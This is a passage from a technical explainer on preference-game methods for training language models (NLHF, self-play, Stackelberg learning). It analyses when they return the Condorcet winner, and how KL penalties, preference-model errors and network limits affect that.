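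Conversely, suppose that always returning some response y is an equilibrium policy. Then P(y ≻ z) is at least 1/2 for every other response z. If there are no ties, it is above 1/2, so y is the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues combine the two directions to show that, without ties, the game has a pure equilibrium exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Duersch and colleagues had already shown in 2012 which symmetric zero-sum games have a pure equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues add that this equilibrium is unique.

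A cycle alone doesn't force a mixed equilibrium. In the four-response table, always returning y4 is the equilibrium.

No training run reaches an equilibrium exactly, so it helps to know what a near miss implies. Let d be the winner's narrowest lead over an even split, so that P(y* ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 + d for every rival y. A policy π gets 1/2 against y* when it returns y* itself and at most 1/2 − d when it returns anything else, so

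P(π ≻ y*) ≤ 1/2 − d · (1 − π(y*))

If a policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 − ε against every response, it returns the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − ε/d, where d is the smallest amount by which the winner's win rate against another response exceeds 1/2. If the winner beats every other response 60 to 40 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 90 percent. If it beats them 51 to 49, the same ε gives a lower bound of 0.

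### The five labelers' votes as a game

In the running example, always returning y1 gets 40 percent in the worst case, against y3. Always returning y2 gets 0 percent against y1. Always returning y3 gets 50 percent in the worst case, against itself, so y3 has the best worst case. Mixing doesn't help, since a policy that returns y1 with probability w and y3 otherwise gets 0.5 − 0.1w against y3.

One can also solve the game by elimination. Response y3 does better than y2 against all three opponents, so neither player has a reason to return y2. With y2 gone, y3 does better than y1 against both remaining opponents. Against y1, y3 scores 60 percent and y1 scores 50. Against y3, y3 scores 50 percent and y1 scores 40.

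Under RLHF, y1 did well because it beat y2 5 to 0. That win doesn't help y1 in the game, because a good opponent never returns y2. IPO maximizes the same payoff as NLHF, but against a fixed distribution of responses. This difference in opponent is the only reason NLHF is Condorcet consistent and IPO is not.

The game also works when the list contains duplicate responses, so developers don't have to merge them first. If the list includes an exact copy of y3, a policy that puts any probability on y1 or y2 still scores less than 1/2 against y3, so every equilibrium policy returns y3 or its copy.

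### Maximal lotteries and the treatment of ties

Voting theorists studied this game long before anyone trained language models with it. Kreweras described maximal lotteries in the 1960s and Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. Let N(y, z) be the number of people who prefer y to z. The margin of y over z is

M(y, z) = N(y, z) − N(z, y)

and a lottery π is maximal if Σ π(y) · π'(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every other lottery π'. For the five labelers, y1 has a margin of 5 over y2, and y3 has a margin of 1 over each rival. If nobody is indifferent, dividing the margin by the number of people gives 2 · P(y ≻ z) − 1. Doubling a payoff and subtracting a constant leaves the equilibria unchanged, so NLHF without a KL penalty and the maximal lottery have the same solutions.

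Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend this equivalence to people who like two responses equally. Write I(y, z) for the share who are indifferent. Then P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z) − I(y, z), and the margin as a share of the population becomes

P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) = 2 · (P(y ≻ z) + I(y, z)/2) − 1

The payoff that leads to a maximal lottery is therefore P(y ≻ z) + I(y, z)/2, which counts indifference as half a preference.

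The result can change if the payoff doesn't count indifference as half a preference for each response. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer *a* to *b*, 20 percent prefer *b* to *a*, and the rest don't care. With the halves counted, *a* gets 55 percent against *b*, and the equilibrium always returns *a*. If the payoff counts only strict preferences, but is still 1/2 for a response against itself, always returning *a* guarantees only 30 percent. The best guarantee is 38 percent, from a policy that returns *a* 60 percent of the time and *b* 40 percent.

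Ordinary preference data may already count half of the indifferent labelers toward each response. Labelers usually have to choose one response, and if those who are indifferent choose at random, the recorded share for y is P(y ≻ z) + I(y, z)/2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that people may favor whichever option comes first, and recommend randomizing the order. With a random order, even indifferent labelers who always pick the first option split evenly between the two responses.

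The link to maximal lotteries also gives an argument for the game that doesn't assume majority rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no deterministic rule for ranking three or more options can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one voter a dictator. Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that exactly one rule satisfies versions of these requirements for lotteries, and that its top choice is the maximal lottery. Their theorem assumes that people's preferences over lotteries have certain properties, such as continuity and convexity, and comparisons between single responses don't show whether they do.

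For a short, fixed list of responses, a linear program can find the equilibrium without any training. It chooses π and a number v to maximize v, subject to Σ_y π(y) · P(y ≻ z) ≥ v for every response z. A language model can produce far too many texts for this, so NLHF needs a learning algorithm.

### Which payoffs keep the property

The payoff need not be the raw share of votes. Shi and colleagues replace P(y ≻ z) with Ψ(P(y ≻ z)), where Ψ is any function from shares to numbers. For most choices of Ψ the two players no longer have symmetric roles, and the first player's equilibrium policy is the one the developers keep. Assuming no ties, the game is Condorcet consistent exactly when

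- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t from 1/2 to 1, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The condition is sufficient by the same argument as before. Always returning the winner guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), and any other policy gets less than Ψ(1/2) against the winner.

The condition is also necessary, as the case of two responses shows. Suppose the winner gets a share t of the votes. If Ψ(1 − t) is at least Ψ(1/2), always returning the loser guarantees a payoff of Ψ(1/2). Always returning the winner cannot guarantee more, because the opponent might return the winner too, so it is not the only solution. If Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2), the opponent's best reply to the winner is the loser. The first player would then do better by switching to the loser as well, so returning the winner is not an equilibrium.

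Only the side of 1/2 matters because the opponent can always choose the winner. A response may have crushing victories over weak rivals, but they count only when the opponent returns those rivals, and the opponent has no reason to. For the five labelers' votes, the table gives the worst payoff from always returning each response under four choices of Ψ:

| Payoff | Condition holds | y1 | y2 | y3 |
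|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: Ψ(t) = t | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds: Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) | Yes | −0.41 | −∞ | 0 |
| Step: 1 above 1/2, 0 below, 1/2 at 1/2 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supermajority: 1 from 2/3, 0 up to 1/3, 1/2 between | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The log-odds function behaves here as it does in the general objective behind IPO. It is infinite for a unanimous vote, so developers would have to cap it. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, it reduces to r(y) − r(z), and each player maximizes average reward whatever the other does. Shi and colleagues therefore regard this game as a natural extension of RLHF to preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. The game returns y3, whereas standard RLHF returns y1.

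The step payoff uses the same information as majority labels for a reward model. Its value at exactly 1/2 matters. If the payoff is 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise, a response scores 0 against itself. Every policy then scores 0 against the winner, so all policies are equally good solutions.

A developer might adopt the supermajority payoff to ignore narrow majorities as noise. But this payoff counts y3's two victories as draws, which makes y1 as good a solution as y3.

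The theorem also covers mistakes in the preference model, as long as the estimate is a function of the true share. If the true share is 60 percent, the game still returns the winner when the estimate is 51 or 99 percent. But if the true share is 51 percent, an estimate of 49 percent can stop the game from returning the winner. Shi and colleagues suggest setting the estimate to 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. They show that the game then returns the winner if the model gives the winner at least 1/2 against each rival and gives each rival less than 1/2 against the winner.

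Order effects can break this condition. Suppose a judge model always reads the first player's response first and adds 15 percentage points to its score. If the true split is 60 to 40, the first player scores 75 percent by returning the winner against the loser, and 55 percent by returning the loser against the winner. If the developer also sets self-comparisons to 50 percent by hand, the first player's best policy returns the winner only one time in six. Using the judge's 65 percent for self-comparisons would restore the winner, because the bias would then raise every payoff equally. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias.

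The same paper gives further conditions on Ψ for votes without a Condorcet winner. Under some, the policy stays mixed, giving probability to more than one response. Under others, it avoids responses outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it.

### Why no simple payoff gives proportional answers

Under preference matching, a policy returns answers in the same ratio as people's preferences. The payoffs in the theorem above cannot produce such a policy, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Bradley-Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner, and those payoffs make the policy return it every time.

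Giving up Condorcet consistency doesn't help either. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff table can make every target policy π*, with positive probability on all n responses, the unique solution of its game if the table meets two requirements:

- A response against itself has the same payoff C in every game.
- The payoff of y against z is f(π*(y)/π*(z)), for one smooth function f that depends on neither the target nor n.

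The requirements describe what developers could learn from comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio π*(y)/π*(z) equals the odds P(y ≻ z)/P(z ≻ y), so any smooth Ψ applied to the shares has this form.

The proof begins with a fact about unique solutions that use every response: the target must earn the same payoff whichever response the opponent returns. By moving a little probability from one response to another and requiring the payoffs to stay equal, one finds that f(x) + x · f'(x) must be constant. The only such functions are f(x) = c/x + k. Against an opponent who always returns z, the target then earns

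k + (C + (n − 1) · c − k) · π*(z)

This is the same for every z only if the bracket is zero. Because C, c and k cannot depend on n, c must be zero and k must equal C. Every entry in the table is then C, so every policy is a solution and the target is not unique.

A payoff that depends on n, the number of possible responses, avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a player gets −π*(z)/π*(y) for returning y against a different response z, and n − 1 for matching the opponent. With two responses and a target of 60 percent a and 40 percent b, the first player gets 1 for matching, −0.67 for returning a against b, and −1.5 for returning b against a. The unique solution returns a exactly 60 percent of the time. But for a language model, n is the number of texts it could possibly write, which nobody knows.

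The theorem also assumes that f is smooth, and whether a continuous but non-smooth function could achieve preference matching is an open question. It applies only to the game without a KL penalty. Earlier work achieved preference matching in RLHF by changing that penalty, and a similar change may work in a game.

### How self-play finds the equilibrium

Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a simple learning algorithm, self-play preference optimization (SPO), in which one policy plays against itself. In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use for a fixed prompt, each round t has three steps:

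1. Sample k responses y_1, …, y_k from the current policy π_t, with k at least 2.
2. Give each response the reward r_i = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P(y_i ≻ y_j), its average share of preferences against the other samples.
3. Update the policy on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to obtain π_{t+1}.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of π_1 to π_T.

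The reward is an estimate of P(y ≻ π_t), which is the response's Borda score against the current policy. Suppose that each update maximizes the average of this reward minus (1/η) · KL(π, π_t). By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the new policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. One gets the same update from IPO by using the current policy as both the opponent and the reference model, with τ = 1/η.

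The running example shows how repeated Borda scoring can lead to the Condorcet winner. In each round, the logarithm of π(y3)/π(y1) changes by η · (0.1 − 0.5 · π_t(y2)), so y3 gains on y1 once y2 makes up less than 20 percent of the samples. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 1, the policy develops as follows:

| Rounds | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
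| 6 | 46% | 7% | 46% |
| 10 | 42% | 2% | 56% |
| 20 | 22% | 0.2% | 77% |
| 50 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

The policy first moves toward the Borda winner, y1. As y2 disappears, y1 loses its advantage and the policy shifts toward y3. A developer who stopped after three rounds would get a model that favors y1, much as RLHF does.

A general guarantee follows from the size of each update. The logarithm of π_t(y) changes by η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t. The policy's average share against itself is 1/2, and for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. But log π(y) can never rise above 0. Adding up T rounds and dividing by ηT therefore gives, for every response y,

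P(y ≻ mixture) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π_1(y))/(ηT) + η/8

With a small η and enough rounds, no response beats the mixture by more than a small ε, so by the earlier bound the mixture returns the winner with probability at least 1 − ε/d. For the five labelers, 10,000 rounds with η = 0.03 guarantee a probability of at least about 93 percent. The bound is loose, as the table suggests, but it shows that the problem is harder when majorities are narrow or the starting model rarely produces the winner. The bound depends on the starting probability only through its logarithm, so the mixture can still return a winner that was very unlikely at the start, but not one that had zero probability.

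Developers want the last policy to be good by itself, because storing thousands of copies of a language model to sample from their mixture is impractical. The last policy will be good if there is a winner and η is small compared with d. The logarithm of the winner's probability then grows by roughly η · (P(y* ≻ π_t) − 1/2) per round, which is positive until the policy returns only the winner. Without a winner, the current policy may keep cycling while only the mixture settles down.

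Other algorithms differ in which game they solve and in whether their guarantee covers the last policy. Nash-MD, from the original NLHF paper, uses mirror descent, a relative of the update above, and compares samples from the current policy with samples from a mixture of that policy and the reference model. It aims at the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Online IPO has the same target. Its reference model stays fixed while the opponent follows the policy, so if training settles, the policy must satisfy

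π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is the equilibrium condition for the game with a KL penalty of weight τ. Its equilibrium returns the winner every time only in the limit as τ approaches zero.

Pásztor and colleagues list many other methods that aim for an exact or approximate equilibrium, including direct Nash optimization, iterative Nash policy optimization and a method by Wu and colleagues that is also called self-play preference optimization. Only some of them have strong guarantees for the last policy. Extragradient preference optimization (2025) has such guarantees, and magnetic preference optimization (2025) was designed to provide them. Iterative Nash policy optimization relies on no-regret learning, the family of methods that includes the exponential update.

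Whether a game with more than two players still returns the Condorcet winner depends on the payoff. Suppose each player's payoff is the average of its pairwise shares against the others. The average payoff across players is then always 1/2, and a player who always returns the winner gets at least 1/2, or more if any opponent sometimes returns something else. At an equilibrium, every player must therefore always return the winner. Cai and Zheng's game, in which a player scores only if its response is the user's favorite among all the players' responses, does not guarantee this. With three players and users split 60 to 40 between two favorites, its equilibrium policy must sometimes return the minority's favorite.

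### A leader and a follower

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in turn. The leader gives a response y, and the follower sees it before choosing a response z. One language model can play both roles. The follower's prompt then contains the leader's response and an instruction to improve it. The method is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

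Without a KL penalty, the follower picks whichever response does best against y, so the leader should choose the response with the best worst-case result:

max over y of min over z of P(y ≻ z)

This leader is Condorcet consistent, because the winner's worst result is 1/2, against itself, while any other response gets less than 1/2 against the winner. Randomizing doesn't help, because the follower sees the response before replying, so the leader's payoff is an average of these worst results. For the five labelers' votes, the leader returns y3.

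Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when both players are subject to a KL penalty, and that without the penalties there is always a deterministic solution, which may not be unique. When a Condorcet winner exists, the leader's only optimal choice is to return it, by the argument above. The follower then repeats the winner, because every other reply would lose to it.

The follower is not Condorcet consistent when it improves answers from another model. Its best reply to y2 is y1, which gets 100 percent of the votes against y2, while the winner, y3, gets only 60. A second round of improvement would replace y1 with y3, but more rounds don't always lead to the winner. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each by 54 to 46, and y4 beats all three by 51 to 49. A follower that starts from y1 moves to y3, then to y2 and back to y1, and never returns the winner, y4.

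Pásztor and colleagues train the two policies with gradient steps, updating the leader's policy to raise the leader's payoff and the follower's policy to lower it. The follower takes larger steps so that it adapts faster. Known results guarantee that the average of the policies over training converges, but not that the last policies do. These results apply when training adjusts the probabilities of responses directly, and may not hold when it adjusts the weights of a neural network.

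With KL penalties, the solution has a closed form. The follower replies to y with z with probability proportional to ω_ref(z | y) · exp(P(z ≻ y)/τ_F), where ω_ref is the follower's reference model and τ_F is the weight of its penalty. The leader's problem is then RLHF with a reward equal to the average share that y gets against these replies. If τ_F is very large, the follower stays close to its reference model, and the reward is a Borda score against that model's responses. As τ_F shrinks, the reward approaches the worst-case result. For the five labelers' votes, with a reference follower that returns each response equally often, the response with the highest reward is y1 when τ_F is above about 0.89 and y3 when it is below.

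## What changes when a real policy is trained

The proof that preference games return the Condorcet winner assumes that developers know every pairwise preference, choose from a fixed list of responses, solve the game completely and let the KL penalty shrink to zero. No training run meets all these conditions. A policy trained by a Condorcet-consistent method may therefore return the winner nearly always, a quarter of the time or never, depending on which conditions fail and by how much.

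### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

With the penalty, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π', π_ref)

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. To find it, hold the opponent fixed at the equilibrium policy π. The opponent's KL term is then a constant, so the first player maximizes the average of P(y ≻ π) minus its own penalty. That is the last stage of RLHF with P(y ≻ π) as the reward, and its solution has the same form. Since the best reply to π is π itself, the equilibrium meets the condition given earlier for online IPO:

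π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy appears on both sides, so in general one has to solve the equation numerically.

With two responses, it can be solved by hand. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer a to b, and the reference model returns a only 10 percent of the time. Response a scores 0.1 more than b against either opponent (0.5 and 0.4 against a, 0.6 and 0.5 against b). Dividing the equation for a by the equation for b gives

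π(a)/π(b) = (1/9) · exp(0.1/τ)

At τ = 0.1 the ratio is 0.30, so the policy returns the winner about 23 percent of the time. It returns the winner more than half the time only when τ is below about 0.046, and over 99.9 percent of the time at τ = 0.01.

Published runs use values in the lower range. Munos and colleagues tried four values between 0.005 and 0.02 and settled on 0.008. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, used about 0.0017, and Pásztor and colleagues got their best results for Nash-MD with 0.001. The table gives the winner's probability at equilibrium when the reference model returns it 10 percent of the time:

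| τ | Run | Winner preferred 60 to 40 | Winner preferred 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | 23% | 11% |
| 0.01 | – | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 0.008 | Munos and colleagues | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 0.0017 | Zhang and colleagues | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.001 | Pásztor and colleagues | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These values are comparable because all three objectives measure payoffs in shares of the vote. Munos and colleagues subtract 1/2 from the share during training, which leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged. A developer who used the margin 2 · P − 1 would double every gap and would need to double τ for the same effect. The τ of an RLHF run is on a different scale. A 60 to 40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, so the τ of 0.05 in Munos and colleagues' RLHF baseline acts on such a pair like a τ of about 0.012 in the game.

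A longer list of responses allows a similar calculation. Let d again be the winner's narrowest lead over an even split. If one player switches from the equilibrium policy π to always returning the winner y*, its vote share is at least 1/2 + d · (1 − π(y*)), and its KL charge is τ · log(1/π_ref(y*)). Switching can't raise its payoff above 1/2, so

π(y*) ≥ 1 − (τ/d) · log(1/π_ref(y*))

If d = 0.1, τ = 0.001 and the reference model returns the winner once in a million samples, the winner gets at least 86 percent of the probability. But a single long response is far rarer than that. If a response has 200 tokens (the word pieces that a model generates one at a time), each with a reference probability of 60 percent, the logarithm of one over its probability is about 102, so the bound guarantees nothing.

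The same answer can usually be worded in many ways. Wordings that do equally well in votes keep their reference proportions at the equilibrium, so we can add their probabilities and treat the wordings as one response. The bound therefore depends on how often the reference model gives the winning answer in any wording.

The penalty can also change which response the policy returns most often. In the five-labeler example, with a reference model that returns each response equally often, the equilibrium policy returns y1 most often when τ is above about 0.43 and y3 most often when τ is below that. At τ = 0.1, it returns y3 64 percent of the time, y1 31 percent and y2 5 percent, while DPO with the same τ returns y1 96 percent of the time.

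### Errors in the preference model

Developers have to estimate P(y ≻ z) from limited data. The payoff theorem of Shi and colleagues implies that the unpenalized game still returns the Condorcet winner if estimation errors don't reverse any of the winner's contests. Errors matter most in close contests, which a small error can reverse.

Suppose the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The chance of reversing a single contest is 42 percent at 51 to 49, 16 percent at 55 to 45 and 2 percent at 60 to 40. A winner with nine rivals still wins under the model's estimates only if none of its nine contests is reversed. The chance of that is 81 percent if it leads each contest 60 to 40, but only 21 percent if it leads each 55 to 45.

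If the model reverses the result of one contest, the game can stop returning the true winner, y3, or return it less often. If the model estimates that 51 percent of the five labelers prefer y1 to y3, instead of the true 40 percent, then y1 beats both rivals in the estimates and the game always returns y1. If the model's only reversal is to estimate that 51 percent prefer y2 to y3, the estimated majorities form a cycle, and the equilibrium returns y3 82 percent of the time, y2 16 percent and y1 2 percent. The policy then sometimes returns y2, which all five labelers like less than y1.

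With a KL penalty, it is no longer enough for the preference model to identify the majority correctly, because the estimated size of the majority also affects the policy. In the two-response case at τ = 0.008, estimating a's support at 51 percent instead of 60 percent cuts the probability that the policy returns a from over 99.9 percent to 28 percent, although a still has the majority. Underestimating the size of a majority therefore has much the same effect as increasing τ.

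Overall accuracy gives little information about these risks. The preference model that Munos and colleagues trained to compare summaries of Reddit posts agreed with people on about 78 percent of the test pairs, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size. The test set contained pairs on which the raters were confident, so accuracy is probably lower on close pairs. An average over pairs also doesn't show whether the errors occur in comparisons that include the Condorcet winner.

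Training can also exploit the errors. By the measure used in training, which includes the KL penalties, Munos and colleagues' self-play policy beat their RLHF policy 74 to 26. When PaLM 2, a much larger language model, judged the same two policies, the result was 49 to 51. The KL penalties may explain part of the difference, but a developer who relied on the training measure would have concluded that the self-play policy was clearly better.

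### Which responses compete

A training run can only compare responses that a person or model has written, and the best of these may lose to a response that nobody sampled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, draw eight responses per prompt from the current policy and run a knockout of eleven comparisons to find the best and the worst. If the policy gives the winning response 10 percent of the time, that response has a 57 percent chance of appearing among the eight. If the policy gives it 1 percent of the time, the chance is 8 percent. The knockout also doesn't compare its winner with every other response, so the "best" response may not beat all of the other seven.

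Sampling more responses improves coverage but produces more paraphrases, and labelers have little reason to prefer one wording to another. Suppose the best answer appears in m wordings and each contest between two of them is effectively a coin toss. The chance that some wording beats all the others is m/2^(m−1), which is 31 percent for five wordings and 2 percent for ten. So there will often be no Condorcet winner among exact strings, even when people agree about which answer is best.

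This does little harm if every wording of the best answer beats every other answer. A policy that plays the equilibrium among those wordings gets at least half the votes against each of them and more than half against anything else. It would beat any policy that sometimes gave a different answer, so the full game's equilibrium also returns only wordings of the best answer. Developers should group paraphrases together and look for a winner among the groups rather than among individual strings.

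Narrow majorities are less safe. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies, unlike exact copies, can change a maximal lottery however closely they resemble the original. Suppose y beats z with 50.2 percent of the votes, and somebody adds a paraphrase y' that beats y with 50.1 percent but loses to z with 49.9 percent. The three now form a cycle, and the maximal lottery returns z a quarter of the time, although it never returned z before.

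For reward models the problem is worse, because each extra wording counts as an extra opponent in the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues, who require that when a near-copy of a response is added, the two versions get nearly equal rewards and all other rewards stay nearly unchanged. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet this requirement. Procaccia and colleagues address this by weighting each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate, so ten wordings of one answer together get roughly the weight that one wording would have had.

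The weighting depends on how one measures distance between texts, and it doesn't make the reward model Condorcet consistent. If the five labelers' three answers occupy equal shares of the space, the weighting restores the ranking that equal sampling gives, with y1 first.

### What is proved about self-play

Munos and colleagues prove a guarantee for the last policy of Nash-MD, whose opponent in each round is a geometric mixture, proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ). With a step size η that shrinks at a suitable rate, the policy after T rounds satisfies

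KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ² · (T + 1))

where π* is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

Lowering τ brings the equilibrium closer to the winner but weakens the bound. With τ = 0.008 and T = 10,000, the bound is 12.5. Even if the equilibrium always returned the winner, a KL of 12.5 would allow the trained policy to return it as rarely as four times in a million. Under the same assumption, a bound of 0.01 would guarantee that the policy returns the winner 99 percent of the time, but reaching that bound takes 12.5 million rounds.

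Zhang and colleagues study a version in which the policy plays against itself directly. They show that after T rounds, the average policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They also prove a bound on the last policy's KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, provided that the policy's probabilities never move too far from the reference model's and the step size decreases over time. Their experiments used a fixed step size and three rounds, for which the last-policy bound would be in the millions.

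Neither paper treats games with a Condorcet winner separately, but these can be much easier to solve than the games in which self-play circles the equilibrium, a problem Munos and colleagues warn about. With two responses, both algorithms multiply the distance between the log-odds and their equilibrium value by 1 − ητ in every round, without circling. With τ = 0.008 and a fixed η of 1, the winner's probability rises from 10 percent to over 50 percent after 25 rounds and to 99 percent after 98. With more than two responses, the earlier convergence result for self-play with small steps and no penalty still applies.

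These results assume exact updates, which neither group could make. Munos and colleagues took a single gradient step where the theory requires a full optimization, and they formed the mixture one token at a time, which is not the same as mixing whole responses. Zhang and colleagues proved that their loss has the right minimum assuming two independent samples from the current policy, but they trained on the best and worst of eight samples.

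The experiments still give some support to playing against a mixture. Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The Nash-MD policy that gave the reference model a weight of 0.125 in the mixture beat all 13 others, including self-play by 59 to 41 and RLHF by 60 to 40. A policy trained against the fixed starting model lost to RLHF 15 to 85. They also tried averaging the network's weights over time, as a less computationally demanding substitute for averaging policies. Both averaged models lost to the best Nash-MD policy. Munos and colleagues present these results as an illustration, since they did little tuning and used no human judges.

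### One network for every prompt

Zhang and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time, reasoning that a policy handles each prompt independently. That would be true if the policy were a table with a separate row for each prompt. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change to the weights that improves responses to one prompt can worsen responses to another.

Suppose a network cannot distinguish two similar prompts, and users ask them equally often. On the first, 60 percent of people prefer response a to response b, and on the second, 90 percent prefer b to a. Averaged over the two prompts, a gets 35 percent of the votes, so the equilibrium always returns b, even though a is the Condorcet winner on the first prompt. More generally, a prompt with a larger majority or more frequent use can determine the response to the other prompt.

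Limits on the network can matter even with one prompt and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In an example by Munos and colleagues, with the responses renamed, a beats b 82 to 18 and c 90 to 10, while b beats c 67 to 33. Response a is the Condorcet winner. If the network can return a only by returning c twice as often, the policy with the highest average reward returns a one third of the time and c two thirds. Always returning b beats that policy with 50.5 percent of the votes, so the game's solution never returns a. The solution's guarantee covers only the policies that the network can represent.

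Sharing weights also makes training possible. Zhang and colleagues used new prompts in each of their three rounds, so progress from one round to the next had to carry over to prompts the model had not yet trained on. Such transfer can improve the average response without bringing the policy close to equilibrium on any particular prompt.

### Checks during training

Each source of error allows a separate check, most of them on a few dozen prompts with short lists of answers:

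1. Before choosing τ, collect votes on every pair of answers and measure how often the reference model gives each one. Then solve the equilibrium equation numerically. If the winner gets too little probability at the planned τ, more training won't help, and the developers need a smaller τ or a better reference model.
2. Compare the preference model's majorities with people's, and sort the errors by how close the human vote was. Pairs that the model puts between 40 and 60 percent deserve more labels. Even 100 labelers leave a standard error of five points near an even split.
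3. Draw new responses, some of them from other models, and test them against the current best answer. If none of 300 beats it, one can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of responses from the same source would.
4. Play saved versions of the policy against one another, since a later version that loses to an earlier one may be a sign of circling. Win rates against the starting model are a poor guide for choosing among them. In Munos and colleagues' comparison, RLHF had the highest such rate, 99.0 percent, while the Nash-MD policy that beat it had 98.2.
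5. For pairs of sampled responses y and z, compute how much training has changed log(π(y)/π(z)) from its value under the reference model. At equilibrium, the change equals (P(y ≻ π) − P(z ≻ π))/τ, and large discrepancies mean that the optimization has not reached the solution of its own game.

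## When no response beats all the others

Condorcet consistency puts no requirement on a method when there is no Condorcet winner, so two methods that both have the property can return different responses. Its practical value therefore depends on how often a winner exists. In work accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues prove that if labelers rank the responses randomly enough, winners become rare as the list of responses grows. Real lists may behave differently, and there is little evidence about them.

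### Which majorities a reward model can represent

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

If y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, the scores would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1), which is impossible. Conversely, suitable scores always exist when there are no ties or cycles. A list without ties or cycles has a Condorcet winner, which gets the highest score. The responses left after removing it also have no ties or cycles, so they have a winner too, which gets the next-highest score, and so on down the list.

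The theorem applies to every kind of reward model, because it assumes nothing about how scores turn into vote shares. But a reward model can still rank the winner first when there is a cycle. In the earlier four-response table, no scores agree with all six majorities, but any scores that rank y4 first agree with the three majorities that make it the winner. Lists with a cycle are far more common than lists without a winner.

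### How often random rankings have a winner

The simplest model of labelers' tastes is impartial culture, in which each labeler independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. With three labelers and three responses there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of them produce a cycle, so a winner exists 94 percent of the time. The chance falls as the list grows:

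| Responses | Winner exists, 3 labelers | Winner exists, very many labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 91% |
| 10 | 68% | 51% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |

Cycles become common much sooner. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, and with three labelers each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. That gives six or seven cycles on average, even though a winner exists about two thirds of the time. With 300 responses, we can make 100 separate groups of three, whose orders are independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or 0.3 percent. Liu and colleagues prove in general that the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of responses.

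Impartial culture makes every response equally good on average, which is unrealistic. Liu and colleagues therefore use the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ and reduces to impartial culture when all the weights are equal. A labeler ranks the responses from the top down, and at each step the probability of choosing a remaining response is proportional to its weight.

For m labelers and n responses, the chance of a winner in either model falls like

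n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three labelers, −2/3 for five and −4/5 for nine, and it approaches −1 as the odd numbers grow. For an even number of labelers it is always −1, because a response that ties with a rival is not a winner. Robert May, a physicist who later became an ecologist, proved in 1971 that the chance goes to zero under impartial culture, and Sauermann found the exact rate for odd m in 2022. Liu and colleagues extended the rate to unequal weights, as long as the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds while n grows.

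A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose there are three labelers and 10,000 responses, and two of the labelers each prefer about 100 responses to y. If those two sets are random, they have one response in common on average, and any common response beats y. So y is likely to be the winner only if it is in about the top 100 of all three rankings, which has a chance of (1/100)³, or one in a million. The chance that any of the 10,000 responses wins is therefore about 1 percent, the same order of magnitude as the exact figure of 2.8 percent.

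In general, let l = ⌈m/2⌉. To beat all the others, a response y needs to be in roughly the top n^(1−1/l) places for every labeler. The chance of this is n^(−m/l), and multiplying by the n responses gives the formula. The full proof also covers responses that some labelers rank much higher than others do. It counts how many responses each labeler prefers to y and multiplies the l largest counts. If the product is well above n^(l−1), there is almost certainly a response that all l of those labelers prefer to y. The proof then bounds the chance that the product is smaller.

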